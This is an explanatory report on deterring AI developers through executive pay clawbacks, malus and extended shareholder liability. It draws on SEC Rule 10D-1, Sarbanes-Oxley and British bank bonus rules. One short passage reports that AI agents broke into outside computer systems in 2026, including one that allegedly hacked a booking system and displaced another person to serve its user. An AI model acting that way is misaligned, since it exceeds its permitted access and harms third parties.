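# Executive pay clawbacks and extended shareholder liability as deterrents for AI developers

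## Why damages and fines may not deter the people who decide

Executive pay clawbacks and extended shareholder liability are legal ways to make individuals bear part of the cost when a company causes harm. A clawback takes back pay that an executive has already received. Extended shareholder liability makes a company's owners liable for more than they invested. Governments have tried both mostly in banking, where one firm's failure can cost other people far more than the firm was ever worth. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), may come to pose the same problem.

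The usual way to make a company careful is to make it pay for the damage it does. Victims sue for damages, regulators levy fines, and a company that expects to pay them spends money on safety to avoid them. This depends on the company being able to pay and on the people who run it caring whether it pays, and neither is certain.

### A firm worth 10 and a harm of 100

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who buys a $50 share in a company that later owes billions loses only the $50. Critics object that the rule encourages corporations to ignore the harms they cause and leaves victims unpaid. Defenders reply that without it people would fear losing their life savings over a single share. Verstein, in *Incorporating Responsibility*, thinks both sides are clearly right. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate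 Torts*, observed in 1991 that lawyers generally acknowledge the incentive to take excessive risks and assume it is a necessary drawback of raising capital.

If a firm worth 10 runs a project that causes harm of 100, a court can award 100 in damages, but the firm hands over its 10 and closes, and its shareholders owe nothing further. The victims, or whoever compensates them, bear the other 90. The owners therefore lose no more from a harm of 100 than from a harm of 10. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. The standard treatment is the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), in which an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as a liability of $30,000.

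Suppose a project could cause a loss of 100 and its owners have assets of 10. The chance of the harm is 5 percent, and a precaution that takes effort worth 1 would cut it to 2 percent. The precaution reduces expected harm by 3 percent of 100, or 3, so it is well worth taking. But it saves the owners only 3 percent of 10, or 0.3, so they skip it. The same problem affects the decision to start the project. If the project earns 2 and carries an expected harm of 5, it leaves society worse off by 3, but the owners expect to pay only 0.5 and go ahead. In general, if p(x) is the probability of harm after effort worth x goes into care, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the whole loss. An owner who is indifferent to risk and has assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y.

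The legal standard changes the numbers somewhat. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking the precaution removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. In the example, a strictly liable firm takes the precaution only once it has about 33 to lose, while a firm facing a negligence rule takes it once it has 20. The firm worth 10 skips it either way. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects American courts to apply negligence to AI makers, at least if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. A negligence rule would help, but less than in the example, because nobody is yet sure what reasonable care in AI development means.

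LoPucki (2026) points out in *Against Limited Liability* that no generally applicable American statute requires firms to hold a minimum amount of capital or any liability insurance, so owners choose how much they stand to lose. A large group can put its dangerous work in a thinly funded subsidiary, take the profits out as dividends and abandon the subsidiary if something goes wrong. LoPucki lists AI among the technologies whose owners will hold only nominal assets to cover the damage. That description fits shell companies better than today's largest AI developers.

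The best evidence that owners behave this way comes from toxic waste. American law makes polluters pay for cleaning up contaminated sites, and in *United States v. Bestfoods* the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay for an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some regions had already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses those regions as a control group. Over the next five years, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent, relative to the control group, at plants whose parents had gained protection. The same plants cut back by 15 to 17 percent on changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution, while their output and employment barely changed. The increase in pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts. But the shareholders in this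 study are parent corporations that can give their subsidiaries orders. The result is much weaker evidence about investors who can't, such as a pension fund with a small stake in a listed company.

### Managers and the company's money

Now suppose the firm can pay the whole 100. The money belongs to its shareholders, but its managers decide what to build and how much to spend on safety. A manager who launches a product might collect bonuses on it for three years and sell shares in the fourth, before the harm surfaces in the sixth. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a final judgment can then take several more years or even decades. Whoever owns the shares by then bears the loss.

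Companies pay executives in shares partly to deal with this, on the theory that the current share price already reflects future losses. Armour, Gordon and Min doubt in *Taking Compliance Seriously* that this works for compliance, the programmes that keep a firm's staff within the law. Compliance spending pays off over many years, but managers' interest in the share price ends when they sell their shares. Investors could correct for that if they could see the spending, but firms disclose little about it. In the paper's model, managers with stock-based pay prefer not to disclose it. Firms with the most misconduct to fear have the most reason to spend on compliance, so a large budget would alert investors to the risk. The directors who should supervise these managers now also receive most of their pay in stock.

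Executives can take large sums out of a firm before the harm appears, as they did at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found from securities filings that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. Those sums exceeded the value of their holdings in 2000, roughly $800 million and $600 million, although many commentators had assumed that the executives lost their fortunes along with their firms. Shareholders who held on through the whole period lost most of their investment, and neither firm recovered any bonuses.

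Bebchuk and colleagues rightly stop short of blaming pay for the collapse. The executives still held large stakes at the end, which suggests that they did not see it coming. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper, measured from the share price's peak. But the figures do rule out the argument that these executives had too much to lose for their incentives to have mattered. Cash bonuses made up only about $450 million of the $2.4 billion. The rest came from selling shares and options, so a clawback confined to cash bonuses would have missed about four-fifths of the total.

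Shareholders may even want less risk than managers choose. When a big financial firm fails, an investor with shares in hundreds of companies loses money on many of them, but the firm's managers do not bear those wider losses. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2013) uses this to argue for holding officers and directors of such firms personally liable. The same argument would apply to an AI developer if the developer's failures could damage other companies on a similar scale.

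### Charging managers or owners

Putting managers' pay at risk addresses the gap between company and manager. A board or regulator can claw back a bonus already paid to an executive, or cancel one that has been awarded but not yet paid, which is known as malus. Exposing owners beyond their investment addresses the judgment-proof problem. Under double liability, which American bank shareholders once bore, the shareholders of the firm worth 10 must pay up to another 10 if it fails, so they have 20 to lose. In the example, that is just enough to make the precaution worth taking under a negligence rule, but too little under strict liability.

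Shavell argued that extending liability to additional people reduces risk to the degree that they have their own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Managers have the control, but even rich ones could cover only a small part of a harm in the billions. Small shareholders collectively have the money but hardly any control. If everyone could pay in full, it would not matter which of them the state charged, because they could shift the cost among themselves by contract. Pommey (2026) shows that the choice does matter when they cannot pay in full.

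A fine on the company is paid from the same assets as damages, so shareholders bear the cost. *Building Better Compliance*, a commentary on Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin's study of corporate crime, interprets their data as suggesting that larger fines will not raise compliance unless corporate leaders also come to take it more seriously. Criminal penalties reach individuals, and prison deters people who have no money left to lose. But most criminal penalties require proof of intent, which is hard to establish in a large firm because knowledge is scattered among many people.

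Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay a premium that reflects all the harm it is expected to cause, which corrects its decision about whether to start a risky activity. The effect on how carefully the firm operates depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagined an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them worse than it would if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at risk.

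*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay sooner, through extra damages for near misses. In its example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part and does each of them $100,000 of harm. If deploying that system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from the catastrophe would be $2 billion, and each victim would collect a further $20 million. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, provided that near misses come first and juries can estimate the risk. Current doctrine is an obstacle, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Shareholders would also still bear the $2 billion, possibly long after the managers responsible had cashed out.

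### What a public backstop does to incentives

A public backstop is a government promise or fund that pays for losses above what a company or its insurers must cover. It helps victims but often weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a firm worth 10 has borrowed from banks. A harm of 100 would bankrupt it, and the banks would have to share whatever was left with the victims, so they have reason to ask about safety and to charge more interest when the answers are poor. If the government will pay the victims or keep the firm open, the banks can stop asking. If it also rescues the owners, they no longer risk losing even the 10 the firm is worth.

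The interests of the company and its managers also diverge further. When the share price no longer falls as risk rises, managers with stock-based pay have little reason to limit that risk, and cheap borrowing raises the profits on which their bonuses are based.

Discussions of AI liability usually take as their model the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the cap. Weil opposes copying it because the public would bear the losses above the cap, which for AI are the ones that most need deterring. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers but charge them fees that rise with the risk, as estimated by surveying experts. These fees could restore the company's incentive to take care if the estimates tracked how careful each developer was. But the company would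 pay them, so its managers would face much the same incentives as they do now.

An expectation of government rescue can have the same effect even without a statute. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive said he thought the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", but that he did not want it writing his company's policies. In a post three weeks later, he wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). The post was about financing for construction, so it leaves open what a lender should expect after a catastrophe.

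### AI developers in late 2026

In 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from several developers broke into outside computer systems. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Australia, a user asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. A large developer could pay for harms on that scale without financial strain.

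Larger damages and fines might deter the people who decide. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that insurance policies of any kind tend to top out around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a policy that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths, Weil's example of a harm no company could pay for, would come to $10 trillion.

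At a rich developer, the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay all the damages it owes, concerns rare and extreme harms. Managers can escape the company's losses even when the harm is much smaller. A $5 billion loss that the company could survive would still fall on shareholders, and perhaps on none of the people who approved the release.

### Four questions for every case

Rules that expose managers or owners to losses differ considerably in the details that determine whether they deter anyone. Four questions help identify these differences.

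- What triggers payment? A clawback that depends on false accounts does nothing about a dangerous product sold by a company with honest ones.
- Who pays? It may be the person who took the risk, or a successor, or an investor who bought the shares last week.
- How much can anyone collect? The sum matters beside the harm, and also beside what the person gained by taking the risk.
- Can the payer pass the cost on? An insurer may cover it, the company may reimburse it, or the board may quietly raise salaries to make up for bonuses that executives no longer trust.

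## SEC Rule 10D-1: recovering bonuses after an accounting restatement

When a company listed on an American stock exchange has to correct accounts it has already published (a restatement), it must recover the part of any executive's bonus that was based on the wrong figures. This requirement comes from Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, adopted in 2022. An older clawback from 2002 also still applies.

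### Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 of the act applies to the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company. If misconduct leads to a restatement, both must repay any bonus or other incentive or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the wrong figures. They must also repay any profit from selling the company's shares during those months. They must repay even the part of a bonus they would have earned under correct accounts, so the penalty can be much larger than their gain from the misstatement.

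Money recovered under section 304 goes to the company, but neither the company nor its shareholders can sue for it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded in *In re Digimarc* (2008) that only the SEC can enforce the section. It reasoned that Congress had expressly allowed private lawsuits in a nearby section of the Act, which covers executives who trade shares while employees' pension accounts are frozen, but not in section 304. An executive therefore has little to fear from section 304 unless the SEC, which has many other cases to pursue, decides to sue.

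For years it was unclear whose misconduct could trigger recovery. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the SEC sued the former chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a California water treatment company that had restated its accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that the SEC can recover pay from both officers even if neither did anything wrong, as long as misconduct at the company caused the restatement. The ruling settled the question in the western states, and it gives executives a reason to watch their subordinates. But the SEC must still prove misconduct, so executives keep their pay if the restatement resulted from an honest mistake.

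### How Rule 10D-1 works

Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, dropped the misconduct condition and made the company responsible for recovering the money. It imposed this duty indirectly, by telling the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company that lacks a recovery policy or fails to follow it. A board that lets its executives keep the money therefore risks having the company's shares delisted.

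The SEC proposed the rule in 2015, reopened it for public comment in 2021 and 2022, and adopted it in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022). The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then wrote their own standards, which took effect on October 2, 2023. Companies had until December 1 of that year to adopt a clawback policy, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*. The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to 5,364 companies, including foreign and small ones.

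Rule 10D-1 covers a company's current and former president, chief financial and accounting officers, heads of main business units and anyone else who makes policy for the company. One commenter, assuming ten such officers per company, estimated the total at around 50,000. Officers must repay even if they had no part in the error because, in the SEC's reading, Congress meant the law to return money that belonged to shareholders, "not to punish wrongdoing." The company cannot indemnify its officers against the loss.

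The rule covers pay received in the three financial years before the company had to restate its accounts. If a board concludes in November 2027 that past accounts were wrong, the company must examine pay from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The period is counted back from when the board reached that conclusion or reasonably should have, so directors cannot protect the earliest bonuses by prolonging an investigation. One commenter wanted at least five years because errors can take a long time to surface, but the statute sets the period at three. Harm from a product can take even longer to surface. If the manager imagined earlier collects bonuses for three years and the harm surfaces in the sixth, a three-year look-back would reach only the last bonus.

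Accountants distinguish large restatements ("Big R") from small ones ("little r"). A large restatement corrects an error that was material to the accounts in which it first appeared, meaning that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The company must announce within four business days that nobody should rely on those accounts. A small restatement corrects an error that was not material to any past year's accounts but would distort the current year's if corrected all at once. Suppose a company gets an expense wrong by $20 a year for five years. An error of $20 may be trivial, but correcting the earlier $80 in the fifth year's accounts could be material, in which case the company has to revise the earlier years instead.

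The 2015 proposal covered only large restatements. Many commenters objected that companies could avoid a clawback by calling an error small, and some evidence supported this. In a working paper that the SEC cites, Rachel Thompson found that companies with clawback policies were more likely than others to report their errors as small restatements. Small restatements also rose from about 35 percent of the total in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020. The final rule covers both large and small restatements.

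Rule 10D-1 covers only incentive-based pay, which it defines as pay that depends wholly or partly on a financial reporting measure. These measures include revenue, profit, return on assets, the share price and total shareholder return (the rise in the share price plus dividends). The rule does not cover salaries, shares that an executive receives simply for staying in the job for a set number of years, or bonuses that a board awards at its own discretion or for operational goals such as opening stores or completing a project. A bonus for releasing an AI model on schedule would therefore fall outside the rule.

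Including pay tied to the share price was contentious because corrected accounts don't show what the share price would have been had the accounts been right. The rule lets companies use a reasonable estimate, which they must document and send to the exchange. A statistical study of the price effect could cost $100,000 to $200,000, according to one comment letter. But excluding such pay would have left a large gap, because 74 percent of companies in a sample from the S&P 500 used shareholder return relative to competitors in their long-term pay plans.

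A board's independent directors can forgo recovery only if it would break a foreign law that predates the rule, endanger the tax status of a broad employee pension plan, or cost more in outside lawyers and experts than the sum at stake. They must make a reasonable attempt to recover the money before relying on the cost exception. Several commenters wanted to exempt amounts below $10,000 or $50,000 per executive, and the American Bar Association called the limits on board discretion the biggest obstacle to making the law work. The SEC kept the limits, which seems right for deterrence because a board that can forgive its chief executive often will.

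The rule exempts pay that people received before they became executive officers or before the company listed its shares. The second exemption matters for a developer such as Anthropic that grew large while private. The rule still covers an award granted before listing if the executive met its financial target afterwards.

### A bonus of $10 million

Suppose a chief executive's contract pays a bonus of 5 percent of annual profit. The company reports a profit of $200 million and pays her $10 million. Two years later it discovers that it recorded some sales too early, and it restates the profit as $140 million. Five percent of that is $7 million, so the company must recover $3 million.

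She owes the full $3 million even though she paid tax on it. If her tax rate was 40 percent, she kept only $1.8 million of the excess and must try to get the other $1.2 million back from the tax authorities. The SEC reasoned that if she repaid only the after-tax amount, shareholders would be giving her tax relief that her government had chosen not to give.

How much she owes depends on how the bonus was set. If the contract had paid a flat $10 million for any profit above $150 million, the restated profit would miss the target and she would owe all $10 million. If the board had used its discretion to pay her only $8 million of the $10 million the formula allowed, she would owe $1 million.

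Suppose that in the same year she also received a salary of $1.5 million and $20 million in shares that vested after four years of service. The company recovers nothing from either. She keeps the full proceeds even if she sold the shares at a peak price inflated by the false profit. She returns $3 million of her $31.5 million total, less than a tenth. Under section 304, the SEC could have demanded the whole bonus, along with any share-based pay and trading profits from the relevant 12 months, but only after proving misconduct.

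Because the company recovers only the excess pay, the rule gives an executive little reason not to inflate profits. If she does so deliberately to gain $3 million, with a 20 percent chance of being caught in time, she can expect on average to return $600,000 and keep $2.4 million. Unless detection is certain, recovering only the gain leaves cheating profitable, so deterrence has to come from civil penalties, prosecution or the loss of her job. A clawback for safety failures would have the same weakness if it recovered only the bonus earned from an unsafe decision.

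### The evidence from voluntary clawbacks

Many companies adopted clawbacks long before the exchanges required them. In a 2021 working paper on more than 17,000 companies between 1996 and 2017, Ilona Babenko and colleagues counted 5,358 with a clawback policy by 2017. The SEC summarises studies that compare such companies before and after adoption.

Accounting mostly improved after companies adopted clawbacks. Lillian Chan and colleagues (2012) found that these companies restated their accounts less often, and their auditors charged lower fees, finished sooner and reported fewer serious weaknesses in financial controls. Share prices also responded more strongly to announced earnings, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2013) also found fewer restatements, and fewer companies that just met or narrowly beat their earnings targets, which is often a sign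 of manipulation.

Michael Erkens and colleagues (2018) scored clawback policies by strength and found that stronger ones brought larger improvements in reporting. Companies with strong policies also paid their chief executives less. This is some evidence against the worry that boards raise pay to compensate for the risk of a clawback, but boards already inclined to be strict may have both adopted strong policies and paid less.

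In all these studies, companies chose whether to adopt a clawback. A board that is cleaning up its accounting for other reasons may adopt one at the same time, which makes the clawback's own effect hard to isolate. Thompson's finding also raises the possibility that part of the fall in restatements comes from companies with clawbacks labeling more of their errors as small.

The policies in these studies were also much weaker than Rule 10D-1. In Babenko and colleagues' sample, 69 percent of policies applied only to people directly responsible for the triggering event. In another working paper, Tor-Erik Bakke and colleagues found that only 43 of 1,123 policies were comparable to the SEC's 2015 proposal. If weak clawbacks did improve accounting, a stronger, mandatory one might improve it more. But that is a guess, because a company forced to adopt a clawback may put less effort into the controls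 that make it work.

Later work by Chan and colleagues (2015) found that after adopting clawbacks, companies were more likely to reach short-term earnings targets by cutting research and development spending instead of manipulating their accounts. The total amount of earnings management did not fall. A manager who cuts research spending just before the end of the year can meet a target with accurate accounts, so no clawback applies, even if the company is worse off.

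This is the finding in these studies that matters most for AI developers. A penalty for one kind of misbehaviour tends to push people towards kinds it doesn't cover. Safety research costs money and rarely brings in revenue in the same quarter, so a manager who can no longer manipulate the accounts might well cut it instead.

Yu Chen and Carol Vann (2017) found that companies overinvested less after adopting a clawback and that their investments became less risky. The SEC notes that this could raise or lower a company's value. The study concerns risk to the company's own returns, which limits its relevance to a safety regulator, because a project that carries little risk for investors can still endanger other people.

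### How often companies have to recover pay

Most restatements will not cost executives anything. If the correction raises profit, or changes a figure that no bonus depended on, there is no excess pay to recover. In a study the SEC cites, 60 percent of large restatements between 2008 and 2015 reduced net income, compared with 25 percent of small ones.

Exchange-listed companies made about 54 large and 173 small restatements in 2021. These counts exclude shell companies formed to take other firms public, most of which had to correct the same accounting error that year. If the earlier proportions still hold, about 75 restatements a year reduce profit, or roughly one for every 70 companies the rule covers. Small restatements also move the share price by only about 0.3 percent on average, so they will seldom justify recovering much pay that depends on it.

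Since 2023, a company whose executives owe it money under the rule has had to disclose the date of the restatement, the total it must recover, how it calculated that total and how much is still outstanding. It must also name any of its top executives who have owed money for 180 days or more. A company that restates its accounts and concludes that nobody owes anything must explain why. Two checkboxes on the cover of the annual report show whether the accounts correct an earlier error and whether the correction required a recovery analysis.

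The rule has a short track record because the exchanges' standards apply only to pay received on or after October 2, 2023. A bonus based on profit for all of 2023 counts as received at the end of that year, so 2026 is the first year in which a company that reports by calendar year could look back over three years of annual bonuses.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal on pay disclosure

The SEC has been reconsidering its pay rules since 2025, when it held a public roundtable on what companies should disclose. About 70 substantive comment letters followed, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *What Is Next for Executive Compensation Disclosure?* (2026). Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure* reports that Uyeda has favoured requiring only disclosures that investors find relevant or that statutes mandate.

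On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed changes to Item 402 of Regulation S-K, which sets out what companies must publish about executive pay. It took comments on the proposal, Release 33-11419, until July 20 (Haynes Boone, *SEC Proposes Revisions to Executive Compensation Disclosures*, 2026). Smaller companies would disclose much less. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* estimates that about 81 percent of public companies would qualify for the reduced requirements. According to Davis Polk, these companies could report on three executives instead of five and omit the long narrative explaining how the board set their pay.

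Companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares would generally still have to make full disclosures. They would make up 19.2 percent of companies, down from 35.4 percent under the present test, but they hold 93.5 percent of the market's publicly held value, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Sea Change in Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026). Alphabet, which owns Google, is far above that threshold. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026), final rules could come by the end of 2026, and changes for the largest companies might follow.

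These changes concern disclosure, so the duty to recover pay should survive the proposal unchanged. That duty comes from Dodd-Frank, Rule 10D-1 and the exchanges' own standards, and cutting Item 402 would not repeal any of them. The lighter disclosure proposed is also largely what Cooley says smaller reporting companies already provide, and those companies have had to comply with Rule 10D-1 from the start.

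But outsiders might find it harder to check whether a company has met that duty. Without the board's explanation, a shareholder who reads that a company has restated its profit may not be able to tell which bonuses depended on that figure.

The SEC could narrow the duty to recover pay without new legislation. It relied on its own reading of the statute to cover small restatements and pay tied to the share price, over the objections of many companies and their lawyers, and a future commission could propose a different reading. The commission could not remove the core of the rule, because Congress required recovery after a restatement due to material noncompliance.

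### Harm that leaves the accounts correct

Suppose an AI developer makes a $2 billion profit in 2027, partly by releasing a model that its staff considered unsafe, and pays its executives bonuses based on that profit. In 2029, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the developer pays $5 billion in damages. It records the loss in 2029. Its accounts for 2027 were correct, because it did earn the $2 billion.

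An accounting error means a mistake in arithmetic or in applying accounting standards, or overlooking or misusing facts that existed when the company prepared its accounts. A disaster two years later is not an accounting error, so the company does not restate its accounts and the executives keep their bonuses, no matter how reckless the release was or how many people it hurt.

Concealing the loss from the harm could trigger the rule. If the harm had already happened by the end of 2027, and the developer knew that it would probably have to pay and could estimate how much, American accounting standards would have required it to record the loss that year. Leaving the loss out would be an error, and a large enough error would force a restatement. The executives would then lose the part of their bonuses that came from hiding the loss, but they would lose no pay under the rule for causing the harm.

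Investors pointed out this gap while the SEC was writing the rule. New York City's pension funds asked it to cover executives responsible for conduct that caused significant financial or reputational harm. The New York State Common Retirement Fund wanted to add gross negligence and inadequate oversight. The SEC limited the rule to restatements. Exchanges may set stricter standards and companies may write broader policies, but the rule does not require them to.

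## Deferred bonuses at British banks and the power to cancel or reclaim them

British banks must be able to take back a senior banker's bonus after a serious failure of risk management, even if the accounts behind the bonus were correct. The rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks treat customers and markets. They depend on deferral, which means holding back part of a bonus for a set number of years. The bank can cancel the deferred part before paying it, which is called malus, but must use clawback to recover money it has already paid.

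The PRA and FCA's consultation paper *CP16/24* (2024) traces the rules to the 2008 financial crisis, when bonus schemes rewarded short-term profits and ignored risks that took longer to appear. The rules have applied to bonuses awarded since January 2011, and clawback became compulsory for those awarded from January 2015. According to Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014), the PRA at first also wanted banks to claw back bonuses after a sharp fall in profits, but it dropped that requirement.

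### Who counts as a material risk taker

Most of the rules apply only to "material risk takers", the staff whose work can significantly change the risks a bank runs. Under the PRA's *Remuneration* rules, these include all directors and senior managers, the heads of important business units, and the heads of functions such as compliance, legal affairs and information security. They also include anyone who can approve or veto a loan worth at least 0.5 percent of the bank's core capital, if that comes to £4.5 million or more.

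Anyone who can approve or veto a new product, alone or as a voting member of a committee, is also a material risk taker. A similar rule for AI developers would cover whoever votes on releasing a model, whatever their job title.

Banks should also consider treating the highest-paid 0.3 percent of their staff as risk takers, or 60 people at a bank with 20,000 employees. Small banks need not defer bonuses or apply malus and clawback. Larger banks need not defer a risk taker's bonus if total pay is at most £660,000 and the bonus makes up no more than 33 percent of it, but the bonus is still subject to clawback for a shorter period.

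### The terms before and after October 2025

The regulators loosened the rules on October 16, 2025. The table compares the minimum terms at large banks before and after that change. The earlier terms come from the PRA's *Remuneration Structures* and the regulators' announcements.

| | Before the reform | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the bonus deferred | 40 percent, or 60 percent of the whole bonus from £500,000 upwards | 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest |
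| Deferral for higher-paid senior managers | 7 years, with the first instalment after 3 | 4 years, with the first instalment after 1 |
| Deferral for other risk takers | 4 or 5 years | 4 years |
| Payment in shares or similar instruments | Half of the upfront part and half of the deferred part | Half of the bonus overall |
| Wait before selling deferred shares | 6 to 12 months | None |
| Clawback for higher-paid risk takers | 7 years from the award, or 10 for a senior manager if an investigation is under way | Unchanged |

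The "similar instruments" include bonds that lose their value or turn into shares if the bank runs short of capital. A banker who holds them loses money when the bank gets into trouble, even if nobody applies malus. Bankers who receive shares upfront can't sell them for at least a year.

### What lets a bank cancel or reclaim a bonus

A bank should reduce a deferred bonus if there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a serious error, if the bank or the employee's business unit suffers a serious failure of risk management, or if either has a sharp downturn in financial performance. The same triggers apply to clawback, the recovery of a bonus already paid, except that a downturn alone is not enough.

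The PRA's supervisory statement *Remuneration* (2025) adds guidance on how banks should use these powers. A failure of risk management can justify a pay cut even if it cost the bank nothing. Banks should consider cutting the pay of people who should have known about a failure and did not act, and of senior staff who were responsible for it only because of their position. When deciding how much to take, banks should consider harm to customers and the effect on taxpayers as well as their own losses.

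Unlike Rule 10D-1, these triggers would cover the reckless model release described earlier. Under rules like the British ones, the developer would have to ask whether its risk management had failed and who was responsible.

The weakness of these broad triggers is that the bank decides whether they apply. Under Rule 10D-1, a public restatement triggers recovery and a formula sets the amount. A British bank, by contrast, has to judge whether a failure was "material" and how much it would be "appropriate" to recover, taking into account how close the employee was to the failure. During the 2025 reform, some banks asked for clearer guidance on when to cut managers' pay, but the regulators refused because they wanted banks to keep their discretion. The regulators can act against a bank that breaks the rules, but a board that likes its chief executive still has considerable room to be lenient.

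### A bonus of £1 million

Suppose the chief executive of a large British bank earns a salary of £1 million and a bonus of £1 million for 2026, which the bank awards in March 2027. The bank must defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60 percent of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). It pays £532,000 at once and the other £468,000 in four yearly instalments of £117,000. The table assumes that the bank applies the minimum terms and that its share price does not change.

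| After the payment in March | Malus can cancel | Only clawback can reach | Malus could have cancelled under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | £468,000 | £532,000 | £600,000 |
| 2028 | £351,000 | £649,000 | £600,000 |
| 2029 | £234,000 | £766,000 | £600,000 |
| 2030 | £117,000 | £883,000 | £480,000 |
| 2031 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £360,000 |
| 2032 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £240,000 |
| 2033 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £120,000 |
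| 2034 | £0 | £0, unless the bank has extended the period | £0 |

In autumn 2028, a recession causes many of the loans behind the 2026 profit to default. If nobody misbehaved and the bank's controls worked, the bank should cut the £351,000 it still holds, but the chief executive keeps the £649,000 he has received. If he overruled his risk staff to approve the loans, the bank must also try to recover some or all of the £649,000.

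If the same facts had come out in the autumn of 2032, the bank would have had nothing left of this bonus to cancel. It could still have cut his unpaid bonuses from later years, because banks may apply malus to any bonus they still hold. But if he had retired in 2027, clawback would have been the only option. The seven-year clawback period ends in March 2034. If an investigation is under way by then, the bank can extend the period to March 2037, as long as it notifies him before the seven years end.

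Moving to another bank would not free a banker from these powers. A bank that hires a senior banker often replaces the deferred bonus that the old employer cancels on departure. Since 2017, British banks have had to write the new employment contract so that the old employer can have the replacement reduced or recovered if it discovers misconduct or a failure of risk management. Bankers must also promise not to hedge or insure against losing their bonuses.

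Malus is much easier to use than clawback because the bank only has to withhold a payment. To claw money back, it must collect from someone who may have spent it and may well hire a lawyer to fight the claim. Malus only applies to bonuses that are still unpaid, and the reform sharply reduced that amount. Under the old minimum terms, a chief executive awarded a £1 million bonus every year would have had £3 million unpaid just after each award. Under the new terms, the unpaid amount would be £1.17 million, about 60 percent less.

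### Why the regulators shortened deferral

In November 2024 the regulators proposed to cut the seven-year deferral to five years. After reading 20 responses, most of them supportive, they chose four years instead.

The regulators' main evidence, set out in the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), was an internal analysis of how long bad outcomes of risk-taking took to come to light. In recent years, banks discovered 70 percent of them within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. This was one reason the regulators rejected a request for a three-year deferral period. For problems that surface later, they pointed to clawback and to their expectation that banks stop paying instalments to anyone under investigation.

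Four years of deferral protects less than the 70 percent figure suggests, because the bank pays the money out in instalments. More than a fifth of the bad outcomes came to light in the fourth year. By then, the bank in the example holds only the last £117,000, or about 12 percent of the bonus. Freezing payments helps only if someone has already noticed enough to start an investigation.

The regulators also wanted British banks to compete better for staff, since most other countries with such rules have shorter deferral periods. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) gives as a further reason that banks had been moving pay from bonuses into salaries, which they cannot cancel or reclaim. If shorter deferral makes bonuses attractive again, more of a banker's pay will be at risk, at least for a few years.

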